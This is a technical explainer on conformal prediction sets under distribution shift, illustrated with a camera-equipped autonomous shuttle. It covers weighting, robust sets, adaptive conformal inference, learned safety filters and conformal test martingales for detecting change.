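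Separate cutoffs for each class need no estimate of the new class frequencies, but they need enough calibration frames of every class. Weighting pools the frames from all classes, which helps with rare classes unless their weights are too large. For example, if debris rose from 0.2% of frames to 15%, its weight would be 75. With 1,000 calibration frames, every set would then include "debris", and the shuttle could hardly ever drive on.

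### Guarding against every change up to a limit

Before the first autumn, the engineers may not know what will change. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) build sets that keep their coverage under any change up to a chosen size ρ, including changes in the meaning of an image. They measure the size of the change with a divergence, a number that is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. One example is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the weights and one.

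They prove that the highest cutoff any such change could require is just an ordinary cutoff at a stricter error rate. If the sets cover a share β of cases under the old conditions, their coverage after the change is at least

$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

The engineers pick β so that this equals the target. For a 95% target, and leaving out a small correction for finite samples, the figures are:

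| Limit ρ | Lowest possible coverage of ordinary sets | Error rate that restores 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 85.3% | 0.86% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 0.23% |

The rise in fog from 10% to 40% has a divergence of exactly 0.5. Engineers who know that fog is what changed can use weights and keep the error rate at 5%. Engineers who know only the divergence have to lower the error rate to 0.23%, which requires at least 438 calibration frames and produces much larger sets. Much of that protection would be unnecessary in November, because even if every miss occurred in fog, ordinary sets would still cover 80% of the frames, compared with the formula's worst case of 73%.

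The stricter cutoff applies to every frame, in sunshine as well as fog, which weakens set size as a signal. Suppose the cutoff rises to 0.97 under the threshold score. The sets for frames A, B and C from the hand calculation grow from one, two and no labels to four, five and five. The shuttle would stop even for frame A, where the network gave "pedestrian" 85%, and on an empty road where it gave "clear" 85%. The sets are just as large if conditions never change.

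The inflation can be smaller in practice. On newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinary sets covered 88% of images when the target was 95%, and 80% when the target was 90%. The robust sets covered more, and Cauchois and colleagues report that these sets were not substantially larger.

The correction depends on ρ, the assumed limit on the change. Cauchois and colleagues estimate ρ by searching the calibration data for large groups of inputs with poor coverage, then choosing a value that makes the sets reach the target even there. They call this approach well motivated but heuristic. It assumes that the future will be no worse than the hardest part of the past, so it can't use calibration frames from a dry summer to determine how much protection fog requires. If ρ is too low, coverage declines gradually. With ρ set at 0.1 and a true change of 0.5, coverage would still be at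 least about 90%.

Zou and Liu (2024), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*, start from several known conditions instead of one. Their coverage guarantee holds for any mixture of those conditions, plus a further change of up to ρ. If there is no further change, the engineers can compute separate cutoffs for dry days, rain and night and always use the largest, and coverage will hold for any mixture of the three. Zou and Liu note that no method can guarantee coverage under an arbitrary change unless it outputs every label every time.

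### Separating a change in inputs from a change in meaning

The robust method uses part of its allowance, ρ, on changes that the engineers could measure. Unlabelled images show how the inputs have changed, but they can't show whether a dark patch on the road now means wet leaves instead of a shadow. Ai and Ren therefore use weights to correct for the change in inputs and reserve ρ for concept shift. They compute the weighted cutoff at the stricter error rate that ρ requires.

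In simulations with 50 input variables and a 90% target, both ordinary and weighted sets fell short because the relation between input and answer had changed along with the inputs. Sets built to withstand the combined change were often infinitely long. Ai and Ren's sets came very close to 90% when ρ matched the true concept shift. The pattern was similar when they used data from New York to predict whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000. Weighting helped but didn't reach the 80% target, the sets built for the combined change covered far more than necessary, and Ai and Ren's sets approximately reached the target for a wide range of ρ.

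They suggest estimating ρ from a small number of labelled cases from the new conditions. If no such cases are available, they suggest trying several values and weighing how much protection each one gives against how large the sets become.

Their limit has to hold for practically every kind of input, so an abrupt change in just one kind is a problem. Suppose 1% of dark patches were debris in summer and 60% are in October. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Ai and Ren use in their experiments, is about 2.1 for these images. With a 95% target, the error rate would have to be set to about $10^{-20}$ to allow for that much change, and the shuttle would get all five labels on every frame because of one kind of image. Labelling some October frames would be far more useful.

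### Using only unlabelled images

ECP, the method that Kasa and colleagues used to enlarge all the sets when the network's confidence spreads out, works like this:

1. Compute the entropy of the network's probabilities for each new image. Entropy is zero if one label has all the probability and highest if all labels have the same.
2. With a 5% error rate, find the level that 95% of these entropies stay below.
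3. If that level is greater than one, multiply every label's probability by it before applying the old cutoff.

This gives up the statistical guarantee, as the researchers acknowledge. Entropy tends to rise as conditions get further from the training data, but there is no proof that it rises by the right amount. The researchers also chose empirically to use the same percentage in step 2 as for the coverage target, which worked for all but the most severe changes. A second version, EACP, also updates the network with ETA, which makes the sets smaller.

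ECP is better suited to problems with many labels than to the shuttle's five. With five labels, the entropy factor can't exceed 1.61, so a label that needed a probability of 0.07 would still need at least 0.043. If fog hides a pedestrian and "clear" has a probability of 0.97, the other labels share 0.03, so none enters the prediction set. A stronger setting squares the entropy and raises the factor's limit to 2.6, but another label would still need nearly all of that 0.03 to enter. The shuttle also has to collect a batch of foggy frames before it can compute the factor.

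Another approach treats the network's top label on each new image as the truth and calibrates on these pseudo-labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyse it for changes in sensing or appearance that don't change the class frequencies. They point out that weights may not be enough for such changes, because the relation between image and label can change too. In fog, for example, an image that looks like an empty road may hide a pedestrian.

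They prove that coverage with pseudo-labels is at least

$$1-\alpha-L-M\delta.$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss on old data, which counts each error as one and each narrowly correct prediction as a fraction of one. $M$ limits how fast the network's margin between labels can change as an image changes, and $\delta$ is the average distance that images within each class have moved. A set can miss the true label only if it misses the pseudo-label, which has a probability of at most $\alpha$, or if the pseudo-label is wrong, which has a probability of at most $L + M\delta$. With an 80% target, $L$ at 10% and $M\delta$ at 15%, the lower bound on coverage is 55%.

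Plain pseudo-labels are useless for an alarm because the average set size is almost exactly $1-\alpha$ whatever the change, as Siahkali and colleagues prove. The top label always has the lowest score, so the cutoff is too low for a second label to enter the set. Each set therefore has at most one label, and coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy.

Their improved version replaces the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the network's entropy is above a threshold. Random labels tend to have high scores, which raises the cutoff. The threshold is chosen on old labelled data, where coverage can be checked. They prove that the improved version never lowers coverage compared with plain pseudo-labels, but not that it reaches the target.

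The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 images with altered appearance and increasing noise. The target coverage was 80%, and each entry gives the actual coverage and average set size.

| Calibration | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labelled images | 76%, 0.9 | 52%, 0.9 | 30%, 0.8 |
| Pseudo-labels | 70%, 0.8 | 49%, 0.8 | 29%, 0.8 |
| Partly random pseudo-labels | 90%, 1.5 | 91%, 3.8 | 78%, 4.8 |
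| Entropy scaling | 77%, 1.0 | 61%, 1.2 | 39%, 1.2 |
| New labelled images | 80%, 1.0 | 80%, 2.3 | 80%, 5.1 |

Ordinary sets shrank slightly while their coverage fell sharply. With partly random pseudo-labels, the sets grew with the noise, so their size served as a warning, although they were larger than necessary at the first two noise levels. The ranking of the methods isn't stable, however. On handwritten digits with strong noise, entropy scaling reached 62% coverage and partly random pseudo-labels only 53%.

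The methods compare as follows for an alarm based on set size:

| Method | What the engineers must know | Guarantee | Effect on the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | How much more common each input has become | Full with exact weights, reduced by errors in them | A full set can mean too few comparable examples |
| Label weights | The new class frequencies | Full with exact weights, only in the limit with estimates | A class that was rare may enter every set |
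| Robust sets | A limit on the whole change | Full within the limit | Every set grows, even in ordinary conditions |
| Input weights with a concept-shift limit | Input weights and a limit on the change in meaning | Full within the limit, reduced by errors in the weights | Every set grows, but usually by less |
| Entropy scaling | A batch of unlabelled inputs | None | Sets grow only if the network becomes less confident |
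| Plain pseudo-labels | A batch of unlabelled inputs | A lower bound below the target | Average size never changes |
| Partly random pseudo-labels | Unlabelled new inputs and labelled old ones | At least the coverage of plain pseudo-labels | Sets grow with the change, often too much |

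## Updating the sets online from observed outcomes

Weights, robust sets and pseudo-labels are all meant to correct the sets without waiting for new outcomes. But some systems observe the true outcome soon after each prediction and can use it to update their sets. The shuttle never receives the true label for most frames, but suppose it also has a model that forecasts, once a second, how far away the nearest road user will be one second later. A radar then measures the actual distance, and the shuttle can check whether its interval contained it.

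Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, widens the next interval when an outcome falls outside the current one and narrows it when the outcome falls inside. Its guarantee holds without any assumptions about the data.

### The update and its proof

ACI replaces the fixed error rate α with a working level $\alpha_t$, which changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

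Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the step size γ sets how fast the level moves. The next cutoff is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the stored calibration scores, which engineers can keep refreshing with recent ones.

With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so $\alpha_t$ holds steady only while one forecast in ten misses. The interval becomes infinite if $\alpha_t$ drops below zero and empty if it rises above one.

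The proof that the miss rate approaches α is short:

1. An infinite interval can't miss, so a level below zero always rises at the next update. An empty interval always misses, so a level above one always falls. No update is larger than γ, which keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.
2. Add up the updates from the first forecast to the $T$-th. The intermediate levels cancel, leaving $\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\,(T\alpha-\text{number of misses})$.
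3. Divide by $T\gamma$ and rearrange. The observed miss rate differs from α by $(\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1})/(T\gamma)$.
4. By step 1, the two levels can't be further apart than $\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma$.

Writing $M_T$ for the number of misses in the first $T$ forecasts, this gives

$$\left|\frac{M_T}{T}-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\gamma+\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma T}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.1, the bound is 0.18 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.018 after 10,000, which takes a little under three hours of driving. The bound is this large mainly because it allows for intervals that are too wide. For an excess of misses, the numerator is only $\alpha_1+\gamma$, so the number of misses can never exceed the intended 10% of forecasts by more than 21. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate is therefore at most 12.1%.

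The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary, because ACI can always output an infinite interval.

### Stock prices and election night

Raising the step size γ from 0.005 to 0.05 makes the level react ten times as fast to a real change, but it also makes the intervals vary more in width when conditions are stable. If conditions are stable and each interval's chance of missing is exactly $\alpha_t$, the level fluctuates around 10% with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points at γ = 0.005 and 4.7 points at γ = 0.05. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable and still let it follow the shifts in their data.

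The main test of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) was predicting the daily volatility of stock prices, measured as the squared daily return. A standard financial model, refitted to the previous 1,250 trading days, supplied the predictions. With a fixed error rate, coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days (about two years) sometimes strayed far from the 90% target, and the intervals for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, failed during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing.

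The paper's main plot shows four of the 12 stocks, picked because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but ACI did well on all 12. The paper also averages coverage over two-year windows, a bigger limitation because they can hide short failures. Twenty extra misses in a row during a crisis, about a month of trading, would lower coverage over 500 days by only four points.

The choice of score also affected ACI's coverage. The test divided each error by the predicted volatility. Without that division, the typical size of the scores changed with the market, and coverage varied much more. ACI works best when the score already removes most of that change.

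A second test used the 2020 votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. Coverage dropped sharply at each new time zone when the error rate was fixed, but stayed near 90% with ACI.

### What long-run coverage permits

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) guarantees long-run coverage, the fraction of intervals over a whole sequence that contain the true outcome. A method that outputs an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has exactly 90% long-run coverage, but its intervals give no information about the outcomes.

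ACI's misses can also cluster where they do the most harm. Suppose a shuttle's lap takes ten minutes, or 600 forecasts, and one of those minutes is spent at a busy crossing, where forecast errors are larger than anywhere else. The 540 intervals away from the crossing all cover the outcome, and $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.10 to 0.37. At the crossing all 60 intervals miss, which brings $\alpha_t$ back down to 0.10, and the next lap repeats the pattern. Coverage is exactly 90% on every lap, but every interval is wrong during the minute when the shuttle is most likely to hit someone. Refreshing the stored scores doesn't help, because only a tenth of them come from the crossing. At any $\alpha_t$ above 0.10, the cutoff still falls among the smaller scores from the rest of the lap.

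ACI also takes time to respond to a sudden change. Starting from $\alpha_t$ = 0.1 with γ at 0.005, it needs 23 consecutive misses before it outputs an infinite interval. At one forecast a second and 20 km/h, the shuttle covers almost 130 metres in that time. With γ at 0.05, three misses are enough. A long easy stretch makes the delay longer because it can raise $\alpha_t$ to, for example, 0.37, from which ACI would need 83 misses at the smaller step size.

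The engineers can avoid this build-up by never letting $\alpha_t$ rise above the target. Step 2 of the proof then becomes an inequality, but it still limits the excess misses to 21. The only drawback is that coverage may end up above 90%, which seems acceptable for a safety alarm given the reduction in misses. If errors at the crossing keep varying as they did in the stored scores, the cap reduces the average number of misses there from 60 to about 23.

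### Repairing the basic method

Later methods keep the idea of learning from hits and misses, and each repairs a particular fault.

Because the right step size isn't known in advance, Gibbs and Candès run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and use the observed outcomes to weight them in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists the steps of this algorithm, called DtACI. The level in use is a weighted average of the copies' levels. After each outcome, the algorithm computes the level at which the interval would just have contained the answer, and copies whose levels were far from it lose weight. It then shares a small part of the total weight equally among all the copies, so that a copy with a large step size that did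 poorly in stable conditions can regain weight quickly when conditions change.

A related method, SAOCP, aims to do well over every stretch of time, short or long. But it measures performance by a loss on the cutoff, and Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a small loss doesn't by itself guarantee coverage.

ACI also reacts only after it has missed, even when the change was predictable. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) borrows from the controllers that engineers use in thermostats and cruise control. It adjusts the cutoff $q_t$ directly, in the units of the score:

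$$q_{t+1}=g_t+\eta(\text{err}_t-\alpha)+r_t\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\text{err}_i-\alpha)\Big).$$

The middle term serves the same purpose as ACI's update. With η at 0.2 m, a miss adds 0.18 m to the cutoff and a hit removes 0.02 m. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) notes that in practice η is scaled to the range of recent scores, so larger errors lead to larger steps.

The last term responds to the accumulated excess of misses. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) describes the usual version, in which this term becomes infinite once the excess passes a limit, forcing an infinite interval. The first term, $g_t$, can be the current cutoff, or it can come from a separate model that forecasts the next scores from past ones. On the shuttle, such a model could learn that errors rise at the crossing on every lap and widen the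 intervals before the shuttle gets there, which none of the other repairs can do.

The remaining fault is that the cutoff never settles. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that with a fixed step, the method returns to empty or all-inclusive sets infinitely often, even on stable data. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the cutoff converges to the right value on stable data, and long-run coverage still holds on any data. However, smaller steps make the method slower to respond to late changes. With steps proportional to $t^{-0.6}$, the step after 10,000 forecasts is about 1/250 of the first one. The engineers can reset the step to a larger size when they suspect a change, but then they need a way to detect one.

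| Method | Fault in ACI that it repairs | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Several step sizes | One step size can't suit both calm and changing conditions | Reacts only after misses |
| Conformal PID control | Late reaction to predictable changes | Needs a good forecast of the scores, and has more settings to tune |
| Decaying steps | Sets keep fluctuating on stable data | Slow to react to a late change unless someone resets the step |

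### The cost of enforcing long-run coverage

Tightly limiting how far long-run coverage can drift from its target makes individual sets worse. A perfect method would produce intervals that each have exactly a 10% chance of missing. Over 10,000 forecasts it would miss 1,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 30, which grows with the square root of the number of forecasts. Fixed-step ACI keeps the excess of misses below a constant however long it runs. The perfect method would eventually exceed that limit, so any method that enforces it must sometimes widen or narrow intervals that were already right.

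In November 2026, Gui and colleagues worked out how large this drawback is. They require the miss rate over $T$ steps to stay within $\kappa T^{-\beta}$ of α on every possible data sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β means a stricter limit. The number of misses can therefore differ from $\alpha T$ by at most $\kappa T^{1-\beta}$. This limit is constant at β = 1, as with fixed-step ACI, and grows like $\sqrt{T}$ at β = 1/2, as fast as the perfect method's natural fluctuations.

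They measure the cost on stable data by comparing a method with the perfect one and counting the steps on which exactly one of the two sets contains the true answer. The smallest achievable count is of order

$$T^{\max(1/2,\;\beta)}.$$

The $\sqrt{T}$ part is unavoidable even without any limit, because the method has to learn the right cutoff from data. The long-run guarantee therefore doesn't increase the rate at which disagreements accumulate up to β = 1/2, but it must above that point. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 steps produce about 100 disagreements at β = 0.5 and about 630 at β = 0.7.

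A simple method achieves these rates by using ordinary split conformal sets, calibrated on all past scores, and keeping a running count of misses. If one more miss would break the upper limit, it outputs every possible answer. If one more hit would break the lower limit, it outputs the empty set. ACI with decaying steps can satisfy the same limit, but its disagreements grow like $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$, which at T = 10,000 is about 400 for β = 0.3 and 2,500 for β = 0.7. In 500 simulated streams of 250,000 steps, ACI accumulated disagreements faster than the simple method at all three values of β tested. At β = 0.3, the forced sets had almost no effect on the simple method's performance.

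An alarm based on set size has to treat these forced sets separately. Otherwise, a shuttle using this method could get an empty set and stop on a clear road only because its recent forecasts had been too successful. The software can mark each forced set and use the ordinary one for the alarm instead.

### Late outcomes

If the shuttle makes ten forecasts a second, each still looking one second ahead, it has to issue ten new intervals before it learns whether an earlier one was right. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse this case. With a delay of τ steps, their update is

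$$\alpha_{t+\tau}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

With a delay of τ = 10 forecasts, the shuttle in effect runs ten copies of ACI, each with its own level. Forecasts 1, 11 and 21 use one copy, forecasts 2, 12 and 22 use another, and so on. The original bound holds for each copy over its tenth of the forecasts. If all the copies start at the same level, the bound for the whole sequence is ten times as large, so after 10,000 forecasts it is 0.18 instead of 0.018. Each copy still needs 23 misses to reach an infinite interval and receives one outcome a second, so forecasting ten times as often doesn't make the shuttle react sooner.

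In simulations with a 90% target and delays of 1 to 40 steps, the harm from delay depended on how long past errors stayed informative. Delay made no difference when the errors were independent, and larger step sizes only made the intervals worse. When each error resembled the one before, ACI could use that resemblance if the delay was short. The benefit disappeared once the delay was about as long as the correlation time, which is how long the correlation between errors takes to fall to 37%. For these errors, the ratio of delay to correlation time explained performance far better than the delay alone. For errors that switched at random between two regimes, the ratio explained performance only slightly to moderately better than the delay did.

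After an abrupt change, coverage fell further with longer delays, but it didn't consistently take longer to recover. When the average error jumped by four standard deviations, coverage was back near the target after 131 steps with a delay of 5 and after 114 steps with a delay of 40. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that this is partly because they used the best step size for each delay, which was larger for long delays. Their measure also obscures differences in recovery time because it averages coverage over the last 100 outcomes. Any burst of a dozen or more misses takes roughly 100 steps to drop out, however quickly the intervals recovered.

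The length of the score history also affected recovery speed. Keeping the last 100 scores instead of the last 250 sped up recovery in 24 of 28 comparisons when the average error had shifted, but the longer history was faster in 27 of 35 when the spread of the errors had changed. Engineers can't know which kind of change is coming, so neither length is a safe default.

### Missing and selective outcomes

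The system never observes some outcomes. If the radar loses sight of a cyclist behind a parked van, the simplest response is to skip the update. The proof then covers only the forecasts with known outcomes, and the cyclists who disappear behind vans may be the hardest to forecast.

The camera labels have a worse problem, because the system's own behaviour determines which outcomes it observes. Suppose the engineers apply ACI to the labels and treat the remote operator's answers as the truth. The shuttle sends the operator a frame only when the set is not a singleton. If 800 of 1,000 frames get singletons, ACI controls the miss rate on the other 200 and receives no feedback on the 800 on which the shuttle acted alone. If the set were {clear} with a deer in view, ACI would never count the miss.

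The remedy is to have someone label a small random sample of all frames, regardless of their prediction sets. Long-run coverage on the sample then estimates coverage on all frames. However, this feedback is slow. If an annotator labels 1% of frames immediately, one outcome arrives every ten seconds on average, so 23 consecutive misses take almost four minutes to observe.

If the shuttle forecasts a collision and stops, braking changes the outcome, so nobody can observe whether the collision would have happened. A forecast of what a pedestrian will do is easier to check, although pedestrians also react to a braking vehicle.

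### A safety monitor for a small racing car

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm built on ACI and tested in two simulations. In one, a model racing car guided by 21 laser rays drove through corridors 1.5 metres wide. In the other, a race car shared a two-lane track with other vehicles.

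The monitor predicts the car's path over the next five steps and computes the smallest gap to any obstacle, minus a required safety distance. ACI supplies a margin for the error in that number, and the alarm sounds when the predicted gap is smaller than the margin. The scores arrive five steps late because the monitor can't compute the true gap until those steps have passed.

Wide margins cause false alarms, so the researchers added incremental learning. The monitor saves the cases it predicted badly, and the researchers train extra predictors on them. The monitor then uses the predictor whose training data best match the current situation. The table gives the share of safety violations each version caught, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct.

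| Monitor | Corridor, normal | Corridor, five rays missing | Corridor, noisy rays | Track, up to five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 40%, 93% | 48%, 100% | 79%, 97% | 82%, 71% |
| Ordinary conformal margin | 66%, 68% | 56%, 85% | 90%, 79% | 90%, 67% |
| ACI | 90%, 56% | 56%, 92% | 96%, 61% | 97%, 54% |
| ACI and incremental learning | not tested | 94%, 76% | 98%, 79% | 98%, 59% |

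With five rays missing, ACI alone caught no more violations than an ordinary conformal margin. Its coverage stayed within the theoretical limits in these tests, yet it missed 44% of the violations, because coverage is measured over every moment of the drive and violations occur at only some of those moments. Retraining the predictors increased the number of violations caught and raised the average warning time from 3.1 to 4.75 steps, out of a possible five.

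In the other two altered conditions, ACI improved on the ordinary margin, but its alarms were less often correct. Incremental learning partly corrected this, but about four in ten alarms on the crowded track were still false.

The corridor runs lasted at most 200 steps, which is short for a long-run guarantee. With the researchers' 10% target and step size of 0.005, the theorem allows about 40 misses in a 200-step run, twice the intended number.

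### Safety filters that can't observe safety

A safety filter lets an ordinary controller run the system until an action looks dangerous, then switches to a cautious backup. In systems that work from camera images, a neural network usually estimates how safe each action is, and the filter switches when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) replaces the fixed threshold with one that ACI adjusts. Its filter, ACoFi, records how much each estimate overestimated safety and requires a larger margin after large overestimates. In the long run, the ordinary controller's actions lead to states below the required safety value on at most a fraction α of all steps. The researchers call this a soft guarantee because it limits how often violations occur but doesn't prevent any particular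 one.

They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | none | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

At α = 0.2, ACoFi cut unsafe steps by three-quarters compared with the fixed threshold, without using the backup more or reaching fewer goals. But the same learned network that guides the filter also classifies steps as unsafe, so these figures aren't collision counts.

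ACoFi's updates have the same weakness. ACI needs a true answer, but no sensor measures how safe a state is, so the filter compares the network's estimate with a revised estimate that the same network makes one step later. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car entering a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Both estimates were wrong in the same way, so ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, its threshold didn't adapt, and the car hit an obstacle.

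Their own filter applies ACI to prediction errors it can observe. A model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image, and the filter compares it with the description of the image that arrives. ACI uses these errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter rates each action by the worst safety value within that radius. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, and the backup steered the car away in time.

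Another test used a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 runs based on recorded successes and failures. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as the new filter. When a person's recorded movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and a filter without adaptation prevented few failures, while the new filter still prevented many.

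The formal guarantee behind these results is weak. With the settings for the real arm, it allows the prediction error to exceed the radius on 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time, and it holds for only 75% of runs. It also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not be true if the backup never intervened during calibration. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety. The evidence for the filter is experimental, and it also supports updating ACI on the shuttle with a measurement that can show when the model is wrong.

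### Reading the alarm when the level moves

Under ACI, the size of a set depends on recent misses as well as on the current input. Suppose a forecast interval that is normally 6 metres wide has grown to 9 metres. The road user ahead may be moving unpredictably, or the scene may be ordinary and the last few forecasts may have been wrong. In the first case, the shuttle should slow down until it has passed the road user. In the second, its forecasts may be unreliable everywhere, and an operator should find out why. If the score is the plain residual, every change in width comes from past outcomes.

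The engineers should therefore log and display $\alpha_t$ separately. They can also compute each interval with both the adapted cutoff and the original one, then plan with the adapted interval and use the width of the other to judge how difficult the current scene is. An alarm threshold calibrated on widths from normal laps with a fixed cutoff doesn't carry over to the adapted intervals. To use the adapted widths in an alarm, the engineers have to recalibrate the threshold on whole laps driven with ACI running.

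The level itself can serve as an alarm. With γ at 0.005, a fall from 10% to below 5% takes at least 12 misses. Under stable conditions, a level that low is more than three standard deviations from the target, so it justifies slowing down. However, this alarm has no limit on false alarms, and setting one requires a formal test for change.

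## Testing whether conditions have changed

Set size measures uncertainty for one frame at a time, and ACI's working level provides no limit on false alarms. The engineers therefore need a second alarm with a known false-alarm limit to test whether the stream of frames is still exchangeable with the calibration data.

### P-values in a stream

The test starts from conformal p-values. The shuttle gives each new frame a score and finds its rank among all the scores so far, including its own:

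$$p_n=\frac{\#\{i:s_i>s_n\}+\theta_n\,\#\{i:s_i=s_n\}}{n}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each frame. If four of 99 earlier scores are higher than the new one and none equals it, the p-value is a random number between 0.04 and 0.05.

If the frames are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The even spread follows from the same ranking argument as coverage, with the random number spreading each p-value evenly within its rank. Independence holds because, if we know the first $n$ scores but not their order, learning which came last leaves the other $n-1$ equally likely to have come in any order. The earlier p-values depend only on that order, so the latest p-value gives no information about them. Repeating the argument for each earlier score shows that all the p-values are independent.

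The random tie-breaking matters when many scores are equal. Suppose the score is set size and 80% of frames get singletons, with no empty sets. If ties counted in full, every singleton would have a p-value of 1, and the p-values would be far from uniform even though conditions hadn't changed.

### A running bet

A conformal test martingale is the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that the p-values are not uniform. The gambler starts with 1, and each p-value multiplies the total by the outcome of a fair bet. A simple bet on small p-values is

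$$1-(p-0.5).$$

Uniform p-values average 0.5, so the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the total by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row bring the total to about 125.

Suppose the engineers raise an alarm when the gambler's capital, which starts at 1, reaches 100. If the data are exchangeable, Ville's inequality limits the chance of this *ever* happening to 1%. A gambler who stops on reaching 100 is still playing a fair game, so the average final capital can't exceed 1. If the chance of reaching 100 were above 1%, those wins alone would push the average above 1.

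Repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms accumulate, as they do with a per-frame alarm. An hourly test on fresh data with a 1% false-alarm rate has about an 82% chance of at least one false alarm within a week. The martingale limits the chance of any false alarm to 1% over the whole monitoring period, even if its value is checked after every observation for years.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the total usually shrinks while nothing is wrong. With the simple bet, it typically falls by about 4% per observation. After 100 ordinary observations it is near 0.01, and reaching 100 then takes 25 p-values of 0.05 in a row, compared with 13 at the start. After 1,000 ordinary observations it takes 135.

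Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, reduce the loss by dividing the capital among bets on small p-values, bets on large ones and no bet at all, and moving a little between the three at each step. They also describe CUSUM, which raises an alarm when the total capital has grown by a chosen factor from any earlier value, so old losses no longer count. CUSUM has a weaker guarantee. With a factor of 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 observations, or 250 days for a shuttle that contributes one frame from each of 40 daily laps. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a long average alone doesn't rule out a substantial chance of an early false alarm.

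Testing one frame per lap is sensible here too. A test on every frame would soon detect the dependence between neighbouring frames, which is a real departure from exchangeability but not the one the engineers care about. Dusk causes a similar problem because it arrives at about the same point in every day's sequence. The engineers can avoid this by ranking each frame only among frames from the same hour. The effect of weather is harder to remove, and the test will flag a long enough wet spell as a change.

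### Inputs or true labels

The score determines which changes the test can detect. One option is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image, which requires no labels. This distance responds to fog and snow but, like any check on inputs alone, misses pure concept shift. The other option is the score of the true label, which rises when the model's predictions get worse but can't be computed until the label is known.

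Vovk and colleagues compared both kinds of score on wine ratings. They trained models on white wines and ran the test on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones, with an alarm threshold of 100. The median detection delay, counted from the first red wine to the alarm, was 29 wines with the distance score. Depending on the model, the median ranged from 55 to 156 with the signed prediction error and from 88 to 720 with the absolute error. Dropping the sign probably hid that the errors had moved mainly in one direction.

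The score that detects a change fastest isn't necessarily the most useful. If a model copes well with a change in its inputs, a test on its errors raises no alarm, which Vovk and colleagues consider reasonable because the model needs no retraining. A test on distances would still raise one. A test on errors also needs the true answers, which radar supplies within a second for the shuttle's distance forecasts. For the camera labels, an annotator would have to label a random frame from each lap, so a delay of 70 observations would mean nearly two days of driving.

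With labels, the engineers can also distinguish a change in how common each class is from a change in what its examples look like. Vovk's *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) uses one martingale that ranks each example only among those with the same label, and another that tests the sequence of labels. The first should grow if cyclists start wearing reflective capes, while only the second should grow when term starts and cyclists become more common. Multiplying the values of the two martingales gives a test of exchangeability as a whole, provided that they use independent random numbers to break ties.

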